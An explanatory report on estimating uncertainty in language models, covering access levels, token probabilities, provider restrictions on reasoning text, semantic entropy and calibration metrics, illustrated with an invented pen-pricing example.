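# Black-box and white-box uncertainty estimation for language models, and generated explanations as a proxy for reasoning uncertainty

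## Uncertainty, access and explanations: the basic terms and one worked case

Uncertainty estimation for language models assigns a number to a model's output that tracks how likely the output is to be wrong. A large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, can produce a fluent, specific answer that is false, often with no sign of the error in the wording. A usable number helps operators decide how to handle a doubtful answer. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, list the usual responses: withhold the answer, check it against an outside source, or pass the question to a stronger model or a human expert.

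An uncertainty estimate can come from the model's internals, which include a computed probability for each piece of output, or from the text the model returns, which may include an explanation of how to reach the answer. Many commercial models return little besides text, so researchers have turned to explanations as a substitute for the internals. An explanation-based method can run without access to the internals, but the claim that it provides the same information they would is much stronger and needs its own evidence.

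### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. At each step the model passes the text so far through its layers and arrives at a hidden state, a long list of numbers for the latest position (4,096 of them in Llama 3, according to Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*). A final linear step turns the hidden state into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

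pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting outside the model's weights. A decoder picks the next token either by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling) or by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding). It then adds the token to the text, and the cycle repeats.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

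| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask to clarify | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

Temperature changes the spread of the four tokens' probabilities but not their order. It therefore affects any estimate based on how much repeated answers differ. The same model, with the same knowledge, appears more certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 2, so comparing two models' scores means little unless their temperatures match.

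At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so software usually switches to greedy decoding, which should make repeated answers identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that answers from commercial services still vary. According to Hydari and Iqbal, this happens because servers process many users' requests together, the batch size affects how the arithmetic rounds, and a tiny change in the logits can flip a near tie between two tokens. Once one token differs, everything after it may differ too.

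### Five responses to one question

Suppose a user asks a model the same question five times, with sampling switched on: "Pens cost £2 for three. What do twelve pens cost after a 25% discount?" The correct answer is £6. The user receives these responses.

| Response | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Four groups of three; £8; 25% off is £6 | £6 |
| R2 | Four groups of three; £8; 25% off is £6 | £6 |
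| R3 | About 67p each; 50p after discount; twelve cost £6 | £6 |
| R4 | About 67p each; 50p after discount; twelve cost £6 | £6 |
| R5 | Four groups of three; £8 | £8 |

These responses are invented, not produced by a model, and are useful only because a reader can check every calculation on them by hand. The answers alone show that four responses agree on £6 and one differs. The reasoning also shows that those four reach £6 by two routes, and that R5 follows the same route as R1 and R2 until it leaves out the discount.

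### Uncertainty about a question, confidence in an answer

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty from confidence, which people usually treat as opposites. An uncertainty score U(x) is assigned to a question x and rises as the model's possible responses become more scattered. A confidence score C(x, y) is assigned to one answer y to that question and should rise with that answer's chance of being correct. The paper draws an analogy to a bell curve, where the variance describes the whole curve and a point's distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations, describes that point.

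For the pens, a crude uncertainty score is the number of different answers, which is two. A crude confidence score for an answer is the share of responses that agree with it, so £6 scores 4/5 and £8 scores 1/5. The uncertainty score is the same whether the user received R1 or R5, although one is right and the other wrong. For this reason, Lin and colleagues object to the habit of using uncertainty scores to predict whether a given response is correct. In their experiments, confidence was the more reliable indicator.

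Another simple confidence score, which requires access to token probabilities, is the probability of the whole answer. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36.

Papers often use these terms differently. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) treats uncertainty and lack of confidence as mostly interchangeable, and notes that a large part of the field does too. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) uses "uncertainty score" for both, but distinguishes scores for a query from scores for a query-answer pair. It is safer to check which of these a published score describes before comparing it with another.

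Uncertainty can also be classified by its source. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and better training data or a better model could reduce it. Kang and colleagues give the case of a model trained mainly on English that faces a language with few written sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself. In 2023, Lin and colleagues gave the example of asking when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so either year is defensible. The pens question has a single right answer, so any spread in the responses comes from the model.

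Entropy gives the distinction a mathematical form. The entropy of a set of probabilities, −Σ p log p, is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Imagine many versions of a model, each with weights that the training data could plausibly have produced. The entropy of their averaged prediction then splits into two terms:

total uncertainty = average entropy within each version + information that the answer carries about which version produced it

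The first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. Suppose there are two versions, and each gives 2017 and 2018 a probability of one half. The total is one bit, and all of it is aleatoric because it lies within the versions. If instead one version is certain of 2017 and the other is certain of 2018, the average still gives each year a probability of one half, so the total is still one bit. But neither version is uncertain on its own, so the whole bit is epistemic.

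Someone who queries a deployed model has only one version and cannot make this split directly, so most work on language models, including that of Lin and colleagues, estimates total uncertainty. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) call the two-way division too crude for language models because both kinds of uncertainty mix in the same token probabilities. They instead trace variation to the input, the weights, the token probabilities and the decoder. These sources are easier to connect to things an engineer can change. However, users can't tell from them whether widely varying answers reflect the model's lack of knowledge or a badly posed question, which is often what they want to know.

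### Black-box, grey-box and white-box methods

A model's internals are everything its text output does not show: token probabilities, hidden states, attention weights (how much each position draws on earlier ones), gradients and parameters. Methods differ in how much of this they need.

A black-box method uses only the text a model returns. With the pens responses, it could count the answers, compare the lines of reasoning, or ask the model in a follow-up for a verbalized confidence, which is the model's own rating of its answer, such as 90%. A grey-box method also needs token probabilities but no other internals. It could use the probabilities of the token "6" in R1 and the token "8" in R5, which might be, say, 0.95 and 0.55. A white-box method needs hidden states, attention, gradients or weights. It might feed the hidden state at the end of R5 to a small classifier trained to recognise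 wrong answers. In practice, white-box methods require running the model on one's own hardware, while grey-box methods depend on whether the provider makes token probabilities available.

The labels are not standard either. Kang and colleagues use three levels, but their grey-box level can include partial access to a model's internal representations. Wang and Zhang, Ou and colleagues, and *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) use only two and count token probabilities as white-box. Semantic entropy, a well-known method that groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, has been given all three labels. Kang and colleagues list it as grey-box and Ou and colleagues as white-box, because the version they describe weights each group by the model's probabilities. Wang and Zhang run it as a black-box method by counting the answers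 in each group.

To compute P(True), the user asks the model whether its own answer is true and takes the probability of the token "True" in the reply as the score. Kang and colleagues list this method as black-box, but they describe it in terms of token probabilities, so it is grey-box in the terms used here.

Access refers only to the model under test. Lin and colleagues compare answers using a smaller, separate entailment model, which classifies whether one sentence follows from another. They use the entailment model's probabilities, but their method is still black-box because it takes only text from the model under test.

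### Explanations, chains of thought and faithfulness

An explanation is generated text that gives reasons for an answer. When the model writes it step by step before the answer, it is called a chain of thought, as in R1: "four groups of three; £8; 25% off is £6". A chain of thought is part of the input from which the model computes the answer's probabilities, whereas an explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it.

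Either way, an explanation is a sequence of tokens generated by the same decoder as the rest of the model's output. Hydari and Iqbal warn against treating variation between reasoning traces as a sign that the network explored several paths internally. R1 and R3 might differ because an early sampling step produced "four" in one and "about" in the other, and the later tokens followed from that difference.

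Reasoning uncertainty is a model's uncertainty about the steps that lead to an answer, as distinct from the answer itself. Ou and colleagues describe it as variability in the intermediate steps, and note that different paths can end in different answers or reach the same one through inconsistent reasons. Paths can also differ and both be sound, as R1 and R3 do in the pens responses. A method that treated every difference in path as uncertainty would overestimate the model's uncertainty in such cases. Wang and Zhang identify this as a general weakness of explanation-based methods.

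Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the answer. If the training data included a near copy of the pens question, the model might have reproduced £6 from that without using the arithmetic in R1. R1 would then be correct but unfaithful. R5 may be wrong but faithful, if the missing discount is indeed why the answer came out as £8. Finding out whether either explanation is faithful takes experiments on the model, because the text would be the same either way. Kang and colleagues use the word in a different sense, calling an output a "faithfulness hallucination" when it conflicts with the prompt, the supplied context or its own logic. R5 would arguably count as one, since it ignores a discount that the prompt mentions.

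### Measuring whether a score is any good

Researchers test a score on questions with known answers. Suppose a model answers five questions, including the pens question, and a method gives each answer a confidence score. These figures are also invented.

| Question | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes |
| B (pens, £6) | 0.8 | Yes |
| C | 0.7 | No |
| D | 0.6 | Yes |
| E | 0.3 | No |

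AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Three correct and two wrong answers make six pairs. The correct answer scores higher in all of them except D against C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. About 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct, for example. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers. With two bins split at 0.5, answers A to D have an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 3/4, so their gap is zero.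 E has a confidence of 0.3 and an accuracy of zero, so its gap is 0.3. The ECE is 4/5 × 0 + 1/5 × 0.3 = 0.06. With ten bins, each answer is in its own bin, the gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, and the ECE for the same answers is 0.34. Five answers are far too few for this measure, but even on larger tests the number of bins should be reported with the result. Wang and Zhang use ten bins and 500 questions from each dataset.

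The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it doesn't require bins. Here it is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.09) / 5 = 0.158, and lower is better. More than half of the total comes from C, the confident mistake.

Changing the scores while leaving the answers alone brings out how the measures differ.

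| Scores | AUROC | ECE (two bins) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.158 |
| Every score halved | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.260 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.240 |

Halving every score doesn't change how the answers rank, so AUROC stays the same, but calibration gets much worse. Giving every answer a score of 0.6, the model's overall accuracy, makes calibration perfect, but the scores can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a paper reports only ECE, its method could have this second problem.

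The choice of measure also depends on a method's output. AUROC requires only a ranking, so it can be used to evaluate an uncertainty score such as the number of different answers, once the sign is reversed. ECE and the Brier score require values that can be read as probabilities, so many uncertainty scores must be converted first.

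## Finding out what a model's provider lets you see

A method can use only what the provider returns, so the first practical step is to list what that includes. The list depends on the model, the interface, the settings and sometimes the account, and it can change without notice.

### What to look for

Every provider returns the final text. The other items vary:

- Repeated responses: whether a user can ask the same question many times, and at what cost.
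- Temperature: whether the user can set it.
- Token probabilities: whether they cover only the chosen token or also the alternatives, and how many of those.
- Reasoning: whether the user gets the raw chain of thought, a summary of it or nothing.
- Prefilling: whether the user can write the start of a response and have the model continue from there, which some experiments on chains of thought require.
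- Hidden states, attention, gradients and weights.

The number of alternative tokens a provider returns affects how precisely you can calculate entropy. Providers usually report token probabilities as natural logarithms, or logprobs, so a logprob of −0.60 means a probability of 0.55. Suppose the token "8" in response R5 to the pens question has that logprob. You need no other value from that step to calculate the probability of the whole answer, but the entropy at that step depends on the probability of every token in the vocabulary. If the provider also returns the runner-up, "6", at 0.30, the remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.15. The entropy is 1.4 bits if one token has all of it, and 3.9 bits if 100,000 tokens share it equally.

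Documentation doesn't settle everything, so it helps to test each item with a real request. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that requests for token probabilities had worked until a few days earlier but were now failing. Another user then tried four models. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's probability but gave a server error when the request asked for two or more alternatives. With one version of the request, all four models answered normally but left out the probabilities. Another post reported that GPT-5.4 returned 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini gave an error for the same request.

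A provider may ignore a setting without returning an error. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude and that silently ignores most unsupported fields. Users should therefore check that the probability field contains numbers. To test temperature, they can send the prompt "Name an animal" twenty times at the lowest setting and twenty times at the highest. If the answers are equally varied, the setting probably does nothing.

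### Access at the main providers in late 2026

Developers can't switch off reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the Claude model may skip it for a simple request. They can't get token probabilities or the raw reasoning from either model.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and token-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so the restriction always applies to them. It can be turned off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that these models can still return token probabilities when reasoning is off. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests to turn reasoning off, according to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, so the restriction probably always applies to them too.

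According to the guide, OpenAI doesn't expose raw reasoning tokens, but developers can request a summary and they receive an exact count of the tokens. The models use fewer reasoning tokens on simpler tasks, so the count might give some indication of difficulty, but it would need testing before being used as an uncertainty score.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude's reasoning text is always a summary written by a different model. On newer models, the summary is off by default. Temperature is effectively fixed at 1, because the OpenAI-style interface caps higher values at 1 and Claude 4.7 and later models reject lower ones. The OpenAI-style interface also ignores requests for token probabilities and returns the field empty. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists no setting for token probabilities for Fable 5.2, and it rules out prefilling.

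The evidence on Google's Gemini is older and narrower, dating from 2025 at the latest and covering one interface. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin posted an error message from a request for token probabilities, and a reply on Google's developer forum confirmed that Gemini did not yet support them through its OpenAI-style interface. Anyone planning to use Gemini may want to test Google's native interface too, for reasoning text as well as probabilities.

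Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a user who runs one can choose what to record. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* confirms that the company's open-weight gpt-oss models give access to their raw chain of thought. As *what is reasoning* explains, this reasoning consists of ordinary tokens that the model has learned to send to a separate "analysis" channel. A user who runs the model can therefore get a probability for every reasoning token, along with the hidden states. A user who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company gets less access. Fireworks AI, for example, returns reasoning text with its responses, but a text interface like this doesn't normally give access to hidden states.

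| Model and setting | Temperature control | Token probabilities | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | Summary on request |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off | Probably | Probably | No hidden reasoning |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No | No | Summary on request |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, reasoning off | No | No | No hidden reasoning |
| gpt-oss on one's own hardware | Yes | Yes | Raw |

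Repeated sampling works with all of these, so black-box methods that compare several responses remain possible. They cost more than the visible answers suggest, because both OpenAI and Anthropic charge for hidden reasoning as output. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens. If a question takes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, ten samples cost about $2, even if every visible answer is a single number. The fixed temperature on current Claude models also means that researchers can't follow the original design of methods that take one answer at a low temperature and sample others at a higher one. A threshold chosen at a temperature of 0.5 won't be valid at 1.

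Switching reasoning off is one way to get token probabilities from GPT-6 Luna, but those probabilities apply to the answers it gives without reasoning. If the deployed system has reasoning on, it will get different questions wrong, and the scores will need to be tested again on that system.

### The providers' reasons

Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for returning summaries. It also warns that several Claude models may refuse a request that tries to get their internal reasoning into the answer, and it labels such refusals "reasoning_extraction".

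OpenAI is more specific about a related rule. Developers can pass reasoning from one request to the next in encrypted form, but the service removes it if they switch to another model family, organisation or user mid-conversation. OpenAI calls this one of its "safeguards against distillation" (training one model on another's outputs). The concern presumably applies more strongly to readable reasoning, since a competitor could train on it directly.

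OpenAI can't withhold gpt-oss's reasoning, but it advises developers not to show it to end users. It warns that the raw text may contain harmful content or reveal instructions that the developer meant to keep private. These risks are a reason to hide reasoning from the public, but not from a researcher testing an uncertainty score. Providers that want to prevent distillation, however, have a reason to hide it from every customer, because they can't easily distinguish a researcher from a competitor.

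Users could once see more of Claude's reasoning. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, which covers Claude on Amazon's cloud service, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, and customers who wanted the same from Claude 4 models had to ask their account team. Now, no display setting on Anthropic's own service returns the raw reasoning. A method tested on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning would therefore have a different kind of input on a current Claude model.

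None of these reasons is about token probabilities. Preventing distillation is a plausible motive for withholding them too, because a competitor's model can learn more from the probabilities of the alternatives than from the chosen token alone.

### Summaries in place of the original reasoning

A method that compares chains of thought will also run on summaries without raising an error, since both are text, but the result may mean something different.

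Suppose the raw reasoning behind one answer to the pens question goes: "About 67p each, so twelve cost £8.04. That can't be right, it's rounding. Use groups of three: £8. 25% off is £6." A summary might be: "Four groups of three cost £8; 25% off is £6." The summary omits the false start, so the response looks the same as R1. If hesitation is a sign of reasoning uncertainty, that evidence is lost. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but the key ideas of a successful solution needn't include failed attempts.

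Summaries can also add variation. If five summaries differ, the difference may come from the model under test or from the model that wrote the summaries, and a user can't hold the raw reasoning fixed to find out which. The amount of detail also varies by model. With Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of a summary are more detailed than the rest. A method that measures the length of the reasoning or counts its steps could rank two Claude models differently only because their summaries differ in detail.

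How much a summary loses probably depends on the task. In Anthropic's documentation, a sample summary for finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 contains every division, so a reader could check the working. OpenAI's sample summary is for the capital of France, and most of it is about how brief and charming the answer should be. Comparing several summaries like that one would measure how much the plans for style vary. These are only illustrations from manuals, and measuring the loss properly would require a model whose full reasoning and summaries are both available, such as an open-weight model paired with a separate summarizer.

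Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem for experiments that alter the reasoning. One way to test faithfulness is to change a step in the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Editing a summary doesn't affect the answer, because the model computes it from the raw reasoning. When a developer sends hidden Claude reasoning back in a later request, Anthropic's server rebuilds the original from an encrypted copy and ignores any text the developer substituted.

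An alternative is to ask for an explanation in the visible answer. The user can then read the full explanation, but if hidden reasoning came first, that reasoning may already have produced the answer of £6. An explanation that appears before the answer could then, in effect, have been written after it. Asking for a worked solution is safer than asking for the model's internal reasoning, because of the refusals mentioned above. The method should also count refusals, because silently dropping them may exclude some kinds of question more than others.

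Turning hidden reasoning off avoids much of this. Claude Haiku 5.5 allows it at all but its two highest effort settings, and GPT-6 Luna also allows it. If the prompt then asks for steps before the answer, the visible steps are the original chain of thought. These less capable models are therefore better subjects for research on explanations, although the findings may not carry over to the strongest models.

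### Which methods each level of access allows

Each row of this table adds to the methods in the rows above it.

| What the user can get | Level | Methods this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text of one response | Black-box | Verbalized confidence; a separate model trained to predict correctness |
| Text of several responses | Black-box | Agreement between answers; comparison of explanations |
| Probability of each chosen token | Grey-box | Probability of the whole answer; answer groups weighted by probability |
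| Probabilities of alternative tokens | Grey-box | P(True); approximate entropy at each step |
| Hidden states and attention | White-box | Classifiers trained on hidden states; comparison of hidden states across responses |
| Weights and gradients | White-box | Dropout while answering; ensembles of retrained or fine-tuned models |

Training the separate model in the first row requires a set of questions with known answers. DNV's *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* gives the example of APRICOT, which trains a second model to predict how often the first model is correct, given the question and the response. This doesn't require access to the first model's internals, but someone has to collect and mark the training examples.

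Raw chains of thought don't have a row because they are text, and methods that use them are black-box. But these chains are now about as hard to get from the leading commercial models as token probabilities, so a black-box method may not run on those models.

The access in the last row lets you approximate the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, but doing so requires many versions of a model. Kang and colleagues describe two ways to produce them. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of the network each time it answers, while a deep ensemble combines independently trained networks. Training several large language models from scratch is too expensive for most users, so cheaper methods fine-tune small sets of added weights instead.

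Users who can't see a closed model's token probabilities can also run its text through an open model and use that model's probabilities, but these measure how predictable the text is to the open model rather than the one that wrote it.

### Checking what a method needs

The reliable way to find a method's access requirement is to go through its algorithm line by line and write down where each quantity comes from. Consider this invented method:

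1. Ask the model the question five times.
2. Use a separate entailment model to group answers with the same meaning.
3. Give each response a weight equal to its probability under the model.
4. Divide the total weight of each group by the total weight of all five responses.

Lines 1 and 2 require only text from the model under test, since the entailment model is separate. Only line 3 requires token probabilities, which makes the whole method grey-box. Line 4 is arithmetic on the earlier results.

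Suppose that, of the pens responses, R1 and R2 each have a probability of 0.03, R3 and R4 each have 0.01, and R5 has 0.04. The weights for £6 add up to 0.08 out of 0.12, so its confidence score is 0.67. Someone without token probabilities could give every response the same weight, and £6 would then score 0.80. This black-box version may work just as well, but it is a different score, so published results for the first version don't apply to it. R5 gets the largest weight partly because it is short and has fewer probabilities to multiply together.

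Some terms in a paper can help you work out what access its method needs. "Likelihood", "perplexity" and p(y | x) usually mean token probabilities, although p can also stand for a share of samples. "Embedding" may mean a vector from a separate model that takes the response as input, which a black-box method can use, or a hidden state of the model under test, which requires white-box access. Dropout and fine-tuning need the weights, though a few providers offer fine-tuning as a service without releasing them. A method whose formulas use only text can still be impossible to run if its sampling instructions require a temperature or prefilled response that the provider doesn't allow.

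The result of this check sometimes differs from the published label. For example, Cycles of Thought uses the stability of explanations to weigh answers. Ou and colleagues list it as black-box in their large table of methods, but its published algorithm uses token probabilities.

### Why published labels disagree

Some disagreements come from the number of classes. When there are only two, any method that needs more than text is white-box. Ou and colleagues' table therefore puts the probability of the whole answer in the same class as BBB, a Bayesian method that requires training the entire network. Getting that probability takes one response from a service that returns token probabilities, while almost no one who uses a large language model could use BBB. The table's separate training and cost columns distinguish the two methods, but a reader who looks only at the access column would rule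 out both.

A third class is useful, although authors define it differently. DNV's grey-box class covers methods that need access to probabilities or embeddings. If the embeddings are the model's own hidden states, the methods that use them are white-box in this report's terms.

Labels also differ because some methods, such as semantic entropy, have several versions that require different access. Methods based on the same general idea can also differ in access level. Ou and colleagues group methods that compare several responses as "consensus-based". They mark most of these as black-box, but EigenScore, which compares responses using hidden states, is white-box.

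Users can't tell from a method's label, even a correct one, whether the method will run on a particular service. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer described moving an application from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini and having to remove its request for token probabilities. The developer asked whether anyone knew another way to score confidence.

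## Estimating uncertainty from answers alone

A developer without access to token probabilities can still ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Most black-box scores start from this kind of repeated sampling. Another approach is to ask the model how confident it is, and some methods combine the two.

### Collecting the answers

Each request should go in a fresh conversation, because the model may repeat an earlier answer that is in its context. The user also has to choose a temperature and a number of samples.

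Raising the sampling temperature produces more varied answers but makes each answer less accurate. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) tested this trade-off on trivia questions with OPT, an early open-weight model, and got the best results at a temperature of 0.5. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used a temperature of 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference. Lin and colleagues point out that scores based on variety stop working at a temperature of zero.

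Farquhar and colleagues compute the uncertainty score from the samples taken at a temperature of 1. They also take one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which they treat as the model's best attempt and mark as right or wrong. If the provider fixes the temperature, a user can take the most common answer instead, as Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) do in *When Models Hesitate*.

More samples usually improve an uncertainty score, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Farquhar and colleagues use ten samples, and Arana and colleagues use five. Lin and colleagues found that even three helped a lot when they used the scores to decide which of LLaMA's trivia answers to keep.

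### Grouping answers by meaning

A short program can group answers that are numbers or option letters. Arana and colleagues' program extracts the final number from each response and treats 26 and 26.00 as the same. Self-consistency means taking the most common final answer from several chains of thought, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. People mostly use it to improve accuracy, but the winning answer's share of the samples, 0.8 for £6, also serves as its confidence score.

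Checking whether repeated samples agree can help identify wrong answers. Arana and colleagues gave 130 prompts to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The answer was wrong 9.5% of the time when all five samples agreed, while the majority answer was wrong 61.6% of the time when they did not all agree.

Free text is harder, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues group such answers with an entailment model:

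1. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
2. Take the next answer and compare it with one member of each existing group. Ask the entailment model whether each of the two follows from the other.
3. If both follow, add the new answer to that group. If it matches no group, start a new one.
4. Repeat until every answer has a group.

The entailment check has to run in both directions, because one answer can entail another without meaning the same thing. "Paris, in the north of France" entails "Paris", but "Paris" doesn't entail the longer answer. The entailment model also needs the question as input, because "Paris" on its own isn't a claim.

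Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to judge whether answers were equivalent. They labelled 300 generations by hand and found the model's judgments 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about passages. Farquhar and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 instead, because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

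Step 2 saves time by comparing each new answer with only one member of each group. This is safe if sameness of meaning is transitive, but an entailment model's judgments aren't always transitive, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups. The probability-weighted version first gives each group C a share of the total probability of the sampled answers:

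P(C) = (sum of p(s | x) over the answers s in C) / (sum of p(s | x) over all sampled answers)

It then calculates

SE(x) = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

The counting version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, requires only the text of the answers. It uses the second formula but replaces P(C) with the fraction of sampled answers that fall in group C.

The pens responses have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so the counting version gives an entropy of −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. With the invented token probabilities used earlier for the same responses, the shares were 0.67 and 0.33, so the weighted version gives 0.64 nats. The maximum for two groups is 0.69 nats, or one bit, when both are equally likely.

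Part of that gap comes from R5 being short. To offset the effect of length, many implementations average the token log-probabilities instead of summing them. Farquhar and colleagues report that this worked in their preliminary experiments but note that it has little theoretical justification.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping with a question about the capital of France:

| Answers and their probabilities | Entropy of the strings | Semantic entropy |
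|---|---|---|
| Paris 0.5, Rome 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Paris 0.5, It's Paris 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Without grouping, a model that varies its phrasing looks as uncertain as one that can't choose between two cities.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of model and task, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The weighted version had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without grouping. The counting version did about as well as the weighted one, so the method loses little performance without token probabilities, at least on the 2023 models they used.

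An even simpler score is the number of groups. In Kuhn and colleagues' tests with the largest OPT model, it had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, close to semantic entropy's 0.83. The gap was larger on CoQA, where the number of groups had an AUROC of 0.66 and semantic entropy had 0.77.

### How little five samples settle

Four out of five responses to the pens question say £6. If the user kept sampling forever, the share would settle at some value, but five samples are consistent with a wide range of values. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives the range. For an observed share p from n samples, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

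[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Samples that agree | 95% interval for the long-run share |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.38 to 0.96 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.57 to 1.00 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

If four of five sampled answers are £6, it still might not be the model's most common answer. A hundred samples would mostly settle whether it is, but at 5,000 reasoning tokens each they would cost about $20 on Claude Fable 5.2. These intervals also cover only how often the model answers £6, not the chance that £6 is correct.

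Small samples of answers can rank a large set of questions by uncertainty fairly well, because the errors on individual questions partly average out. They're much less useful for deciding whether to trust a single answer.

Small samples also make the entropy estimate too low on average. Suppose the long-run shares are 0.8 for £6 and 0.2 for one other answer. All five samples will be £6 about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the score will be zero. Averaged over all possible sets of five, the counting version gives 0.38 nats, although the true value is 0.50.

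McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found the same bias in real models. They took the weighted version with 100 samples as the truth, and the counting version fell short of it at the usual sample sizes. Their remedy draws on ecology, where researchers who have caught a few species want to know how many they have missed. If k groups appear in n samples, and f of them appear only once, an estimate of the total number of meanings is

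kn / (n − f)

For the pens responses, k = 2, n = 5 and f = 1, so the estimate is 2.5 meanings. The formula divides by zero if every answer is different, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with one of the graph measures described below and use the result to correct the entropy. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, this correction cut the mean squared error of the entropy estimate for Gemma 3 from 1.79 to 0.69.

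A better estimate of entropy isn't necessarily the best way to detect mistakes. In the same experiments, the corrected entropy flagged wrong answers better than other versions of semantic entropy, but the estimated number of meanings did even better.

### Similarity without fixed groups

Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision on whether each pair of answers is equivalent. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Olympia" and "Greece" as answers to which city had Zeus as its patron. These answers are related but not equivalent. Their graph measures keep the degree of similarity. Each answer is a point in a graph, and each pair of answers has a link with a weight w from 0 to 1. This weight is the entailment model's probability that one answer entails the other, averaged over both directions.

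The simplest measure, Deg, gives each answer a confidence score equal to its average similarity to all m samples, including itself. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the average of these scores. Suppose the pens answers have a similarity of 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't. Each answer's confidence score is then the share of samples that give the same answer, which is 4/5 for each £6 and 1/5 for £8. The average is 0.68, so the uncertainty is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32.

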